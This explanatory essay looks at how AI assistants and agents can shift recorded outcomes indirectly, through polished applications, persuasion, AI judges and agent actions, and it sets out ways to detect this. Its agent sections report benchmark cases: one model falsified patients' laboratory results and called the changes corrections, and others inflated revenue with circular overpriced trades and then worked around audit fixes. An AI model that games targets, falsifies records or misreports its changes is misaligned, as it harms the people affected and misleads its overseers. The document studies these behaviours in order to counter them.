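| Source of the gain | Few applicants have the assistant | Every applicant has it |
|---|---|---|
| Better-matched applications | +2 | 0 to +2 |
| Polished writing | +3 | 0 |
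| More applications | +1 | 0 |
| Total | +6 | 0 to +2 |

Even the 2 points for better matching may not appear in a count of interviews. If employers have a fixed number of interview slots, the share of applicants who get one cannot rise, however well the applications suit the jobs. The benefit would appear later, for example in people staying longer in their new jobs.

The trial could also exaggerate what users gain. If both groups apply for the same jobs, every interview that a user takes from the comparison group widens the gap twice, by raising the users' share and lowering the other group's.

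In April 2023, Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for short jobs such as building a website, gave some members a tool that drafts cover letters. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, analysed more than 5 million letters from before and after the launch. Access to the tool made letters fit the job posts more closely and may have raised the chance of hearing back from an employer by about 5%, though that estimate was fragile. Across the site, however, the link between a well-tailored letter and a reply weakened by 52%, and employers paid more attention to work history. The total numbers of interviews, hires and completed jobs did not detectably change. The data cover only the first five months after the launch, when members used the tool for about one letter in six, so the long-term effect could differ.

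When AI polishes everyone's applications, some applicants can end up worse off than before. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied the same site and found that before AI writing tools spread, a tailored proposal predicted whether the worker would finish the job successfully, but afterward it did not. They then simulated a market in which employers learn nothing from written proposals. Employers in that market hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

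### Persuading the user to act

Users decide whether to buy a fund or file a lawsuit, so an assistant can change what gets recorded just by talking to them.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested this at the University of Bayreuth with a choice that has a right answer. Participants picked one of two funds that followed the same imaginary share index but charged different fees. One took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, and the other took 6 units and 3%. Growth was the same in both, so the better fund was the one with the higher value of

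(payment − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee)

For somebody who paid in 100 units at a time, this comes to 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 for the first fund and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 for the second, so the second fund was better whatever the market did. For payments below about 67 units, the first was better.

Without advice, 64% of participants chose the better fund. The share rose to 87% when a chatbot was instructed to promote the better fund and fell to 34% when it was instructed to promote the worse one. The chatbot's model could compare the fees correctly, since it picked the better fund in 99% of tests when the researchers asked it neutrally. Telling participants that the chatbot came from their bank and that the bank might profit from their choice made no detectable difference. Human advisers working for a commission had less influence. 80% of their clients chose the better fund when the advisers promoted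 it, and 49% did when the advisers promoted the worse one.

If a bank had judged this chatbot by sales of the fund it promoted, the bank would have counted both cases as successes, because most people bought that fund in each (87% and 66%). But in one of them the chatbot had led many customers into a mistake.

AI persuasion can also increase real donations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, let people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Those who had talked to an AI about the charity gave about 21p more than those who had chatted about something neutral. Professional fundraisers raised donations by about 7p. When people were given a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraiser conversations had a detectable effect. A charity's accounts do not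 show whether donors were glad to have given. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on what people do, as well as what they think.

The assistants in these experiments were instructed to persuade, and the conversations were about what the researchers measured. Influence is much weaker when the subject only comes up in passing. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of 3,160 people a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for one openly persuasive conversation. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues more broadly that the large effects in studies have not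 appeared in the real world.

An assistant is more likely to move a record when users ask it about the decision being recorded. A general chatbot probably has little effect on its users' votes. A financial assistant whose users ask which fund to buy is much closer to the Bayreuth experiment. The Sichuan chatbot steered prescriptions and tests although nobody had told it to persuade anyone.

### Writing to the person who decides

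An assistant can also influence someone else's decision by improving what the user sends them. The best evidence comes from complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American agency that forwards them to banks and other financial companies and publishes how the companies respond. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, ran an AI detector on 1,134,512 complaints. The share that the detector rated as almost certainly AI-written rose from near zero before ChatGPT to 9.8% in March 2024. Companies offered some form of relief for 49.3% of these complaints, compared with 39.9% of those that looked human-written.

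People who use AI may have different complaints from people who don't, so Shin and colleagues looked for something that affects AI use but not the merits of a case. They used how many households in each complainant's area had internet access and how many residents spoke a language other than English at home. Both predicted AI use. If they affected relief only through AI use, AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 4.9 to 8.9. The researchers found no significant link between these two measures and relief in the period before ChatGPT, which supports the assumption but doesn't rule out some other change in the same areas after 2022.

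The effect remained when the researchers also controlled for what the complaints were about. In three experiments with 1,010 people acting as complaint handlers, AI editing made relief more likely even though the facts stayed the same. Companies therefore seem to respond to clarity and a professional tone as well as to the facts.

Writing help also affects employers' decisions. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) describes a 2021 experiment with 480,948 people joining an online labour market. A random half got software that pointed out spelling, grammar and style problems in their profiles. It raised their chance of finding work by 8%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 13%. They did not send more applications, so the gain came from how employers reacted to the profiles. The software was simpler than a modern assistant,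 which can write the whole profile.

### Changing who appears in the record

An assistant can move an average simply by changing whose results are counted, as with win rates in court. AI may have increased the number of job applications as well as lawsuits. Cui and colleagues cite LinkedIn's report that applications rose 45% in one year, an increase many people attribute largely to AI.

People can also drop out. Suppose 100 students would average 60 in an exam, and an assistant advises the ten weakest, who would average 40, to leave the course beforehand. The average of the remaining students is

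(100 × 60 − 10 × 40) ÷ 90 ≈ 62.2

The course appears to have improved by 2.2 points, although nobody has learned anything. The advice may have been good for those ten students, but the exam average isn't evidence of that either. Researchers can avoid this problem by following everyone who had access, as Oreopoulos and Low did in Tennessee.

A simple comparison of the CFPB data probably understates AI's effect because of who chose to use it. The odds of relief were about 22% higher for AI-assisted complaints with controls only for the date and type of complaint, and about 40% higher with fuller controls and a correction for who chose to use AI. Shin and colleagues conclude that people who would otherwise have done badly were more likely to use AI. Early use was also highest in areas where many residents spoke another language at home.

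### When the judge is also an AI

Some employers screen résumés with AI, and some schools use it to mark essays. An assistant's writing may then score higher because the AI judging it rates that style highly.

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models rewrite 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI tools were common. They then simulated hiring in 24 occupations with AI screeners. Applicants who used the same model as the screener were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés.

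Whether models prefer their own writing to that of other models is less clear. Xu and colleagues found this preference in some models but not consistently in others, including GPT-4o. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) reports that models choosing between two descriptions of the same product or research paper usually favour the AI-written one. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyses later data from that project, in which five models judged one another's texts. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones at least 77% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. But a model's extra preference for its own text was only 1.9 percentage points, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.6. An assistant could therefore benefit from an AI judge even if a different company made the judge.

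A pupil whose assistant only makes the English more formal might get a better mark from an AI marker for the same argument. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two AI markers gave essays lower scores for informal language or non-native phrasing, but these features hardly affected their scores for mathematics. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites research in which AI markers tended to rate AI-written essays above human ones.

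The facts can still matter far more than the style. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had AI rewrite CFPB complaints in the styles of people of different ages, education and income, then gave them to three AI systems that decided on a remedy. The systems responded at least 49 times as strongly to relevant facts as to these styles, and the average chance of getting money differed by no more than half a percentage point between any two groups. Yet a change of wording could still decide an individual case, as two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money in 2.6% to 6.3% of comparisons. Priest mainly compared AI rewrites with one another, so these results do not show whether the systems would treat AI-written complaints differently from human-written ones.

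### Acting as the user's agent

If an assistant can only talk, someone else has to change the record. An *agent*, an AI system that carries out tasks itself, may be able to change it alone. The Oklahoma television station KJRH reports that ChatGPT can now read transactions from accounts at more than 12,000 financial institutions, and that Robinhood offers a credit card that an AI can use to make purchases. Other agents fill in forms or update business records.

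An assistant that acts for a user can change a record that someone else keeps. For example, an agent whose developer judges it by users' credit scores could use a user's rent money to pay off a credit card. The bank would record each payment accurately and the score would improve, but the user would fall behind with a landlord who does not report to the credit bureau.

Agents can also falsify records. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 40 simulated jobs with performance targets. In one job, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. One model changed the laboratory results of 25 other patients so that they would qualify, and described the changes as corrections. Across all the jobs, the share of runs with a serious violation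 ranged from 0% to 62.8%, depending on the model. The researchers built loopholes into some of the simulations, so these rates are not estimates of how often agents misbehave in real jobs. The clinical trial example does show that the reliability of laboratory results, which are normally among the most trustworthy medical records, depends on controls over who can edit them.

### When the record becomes a target

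Most of the changes described so far could happen without anybody aiming for them. The problem gets worse when a developer trains an assistant to raise a recorded figure, or keeps whichever version raises it most. A measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target, a pattern economists call Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart.

*CoffeeBench* (2026) tested AI agents that ran firms in a simulated coffee market. When the agents were only trying to maximize profit, the researchers saw no misconduct. They then told the agents running two rival roasting firms that the board would replace them unless they reached $20,000 in revenue within 30 days. In all three runs where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran both firms, each firm sold the other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price, and recorded $30,000 in revenue. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the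 other firm under the same target, it refused such a trade every time.

The instructions said that only revenue mattered, which is more pressure than most managers would apply. But the researchers only stated the target in the instructions. A developer who trains a model on revenue repeatedly rewards whatever raises it, including methods that nobody has noticed. Williams and Carroll's models learned to manipulate simulated users through this kind of training, with approval as the target.

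In the economist George Baker's 2002 model of distorted performance measures, a worker divides effort among several activities, each of which adds something to the measure and something to the true goal. A measure is a good target only if the activities that raise it most also serve the goal most. A measure that has tracked the goal closely in the past may still fail this condition, because rewarding it changes what the worker does.

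For the job-search assistant, suppose each unit of effort adds 2 points to the interview rate if it goes into matching, 3 if it goes into polish and 1 if it goes into sending more applications. Assume, optimistically, that once everybody has the assistant, the whole gain from matching lasts and the gains from polish and extra applications disappear. Extra effort on one activity takes more and more effort away from the others, so let the squares of the three efforts add up to 3. The table shows the best division of effort for each target.

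| Target | Effort on matching | Effort on polish | Effort on more applications | Gain in interviews at first | Gain that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal effort) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.0 points | 2.0 points |
| Interviews | 0.93 | 1.39 | 0.46 | 6.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Lasting gain | 1.73 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |

Training on interviews raises the record from 6.0 to 6.5 points but slightly lowers the lasting gain. It achieves only about 53% of the lasting gain that was possible. Baker's theory gives that percentage directly, as the cosine of the angle between the activities' effects on the measure (2, 3, 1) and on the goal (2, 0, 0):

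cos θ = (2 × 2 + 3 × 0 + 1 × 0) ÷ (√14 × 2) ≈ 0.53

A value of 1 would mean no distortion. The real result could be worse than 0.53, because a language model can polish a letter far more easily than it can find a suitable job.

Delays in records make it harder to choose a training target. Training works best with many quick results, so a developer will find homework marks, interviews and sales more convenient than later exams or wages. But the quick records are often the ones an assistant can most easily influence.

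### When influence is a real benefit

Some of what an assistant achieves through better writing does help the user. If a bank wrongly charged someone $200 and a clear letter gets the money back, the whole refund is realized benefit, whatever persuaded the bank to pay it. Shin and colleagues go further and call AI an equalizer, because it seems to help people who would otherwise struggle to make their case.

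A refund record shows that the user got the money they wanted, whereas a coursework mark is supposed to show what the student knows.

Refunds also differ from interviews, because one customer's refund need not prevent another's. If companies judge each complaint separately, everybody could gain from clearer letters. But if companies have a fixed budget for refunds, or become less impressed as polished complaints become common, the advantage will shrink. The CFPB data end when fewer than one complaint in ten showed clear signs of AI, which is too early to show which happens. "Relief" also includes much besides money. In Priest's historical figures, 2.6% of complaints received monetary relief and 31.8% received other kinds.

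Good writing can also help the reader. In van Inwegen and colleagues' experiment, employers privately rated workers after each job. Workers who had received writing help scored 8.84 out of 10, almost exactly the same as those who had not. If polished writing had tricked employers into hiring worse workers, these ratings should have been lower. The researchers think better writing made it easier for employers to see what applicants could do. They could not measure how many other applicants lost work as a result, so the benefit to all jobseekers together was probably smaller than 8%.

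Researchers need to decide whose benefit they are measuring before they call an effect indirect. A user who gets an undeserved refund gains, but the company or its other customers pay for it. A government deciding whether to offer the assistant to everyone should subtract that loss, though the user has no reason to.

### How to detect indirect influence

A useful first check is to look at outcomes that the assistant should not affect. Suppose a school introduces an AI mathematics tutor, and mathematics coursework marks rise by 8 points. If history coursework marks rise by 6, pupils are probably using the tutor to write their coursework, since it does not teach history. This check is imperfect because a pupil who gains confidence in one subject may work harder in another. Shin and colleagues used similar logic when they checked complaints from before ChatGPT, since an effect of AI should not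 appear before people had access to it.

Another check is to rewrite letters from users and non-users in one plain style, keeping the facts, and ask judges who don't know which is which to decide the cases again. Any remaining advantage comes from the content. In Priest's study, this kind of rewriting removed about 90% of one model's small preferences for educated and wealthier styles, and the model remained just as sensitive to the facts. But the rewriting reversed two of another system's preferences and did not make individual decisions more consistent. Xu and colleagues reduced AI résumé screeners' preference for AI-written text by 17% to 63% with simple measures, such as telling the screener to ignore where a résumé came from.

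The content also needs checking, because an assistant that polishes a letter may change the facts. Priest instructed the models to preserve every fact, yet one AI auditor judged that 3.3% of the rewrites contained a change that could affect the decision, and another put the figure at 11.7%. The gap between those figures suggests that people should check at least some of the cases.

An audit of a random sample can find such changes without anybody reading every file. If a share *q* of records contains a false entry, the chance that an audit of *n* records finds at least one is

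1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If 2% of records contain false entries, an audit of 150 records has a 95% chance of finding at least one. The auditors must choose the sample themselves and compare it with something the assistant could not edit, such as a laboratory's original results. Audits may also deter misconduct. In *CoffeeBench*, adding a one-sentence audit warning to the instructions stopped the sales at inflated prices, although the agents then pursued the target in other ways, such as selling below cost.

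Fixing a known loophole is less reliable. The researchers also tried a profit target, and the two GPT-6 Astra agents again sold each other overpriced coffee, which they kept on their books at the inflated price. Such trades became rare when the researchers revalued the stock at market prices at the end of each run. But the agents then stopped selling one kind of coffee to shops and traded it with each other at the highest price the revaluation allowed.

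Developers should keep some records out of training, preferably held by an outside body that does not report results for every new version. A developer who sees the results each time and keeps the best version is still using the record as a target, even without training on it. If 20 versions are equally good, the best result among them will on average be about 1.9 standard errors too high by chance alone, so the chosen version needs a fresh test.

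Several records with different weaknesses are harder to move together than one. For the job-search assistant, researchers could use these:

| Record | What could raise it without a better match |
|---|---|
| Interviews | Polished letters and more applications |
| Job offers | Help from AI during a remote interview |
| Employer's rating after three months | AI doing part of the work |
| Earnings after a year | Taking jobs that other applicants would have had |

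Looking for disagreement among such records is more informative than averaging them. If interviews rise by 6 points but job offers and earnings do not change, the assistant has probably improved application letters more than the matches between applicants and jobs. In *CoffeeBench*, each firm's revenue rose by $30,000, but the firms were trading goods back and forth on 90-day credit, so checking their cash would have exposed the scheme.

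The most direct method is to measure the outcome again under supervision, without the assistant. A school can give a random sample of pupils a short test in the classroom, and a clinic can have a nurse check blood pressure readings that patients entered with an assistant's help. If both measures use the same scale, then

indirect influence ≈ effect on the usual record − effect on the supervised measure

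Suppose an AI tutor raises students' marks by 8 points on coursework and by 3 points on supervised work. If both kinds of work test the same skills, about 5 of the 8 points come from something other than improved skills. A small sample is enough to detect a large gap, so the comparison need not be expensive.

Supervision does not help when the assistant has persuaded the user, because the purchase or lawsuit did happen and checking again will confirm it. Researchers then need an independent standard for judging the decision. The Bayreuth experiment had one, since the fees determined which fund was better. For real investments, researchers could at least check whether users pay higher fees than necessary for the same kind of fund. For lawsuits, lawyers' blind ratings of the underlying facts could provide the standard.
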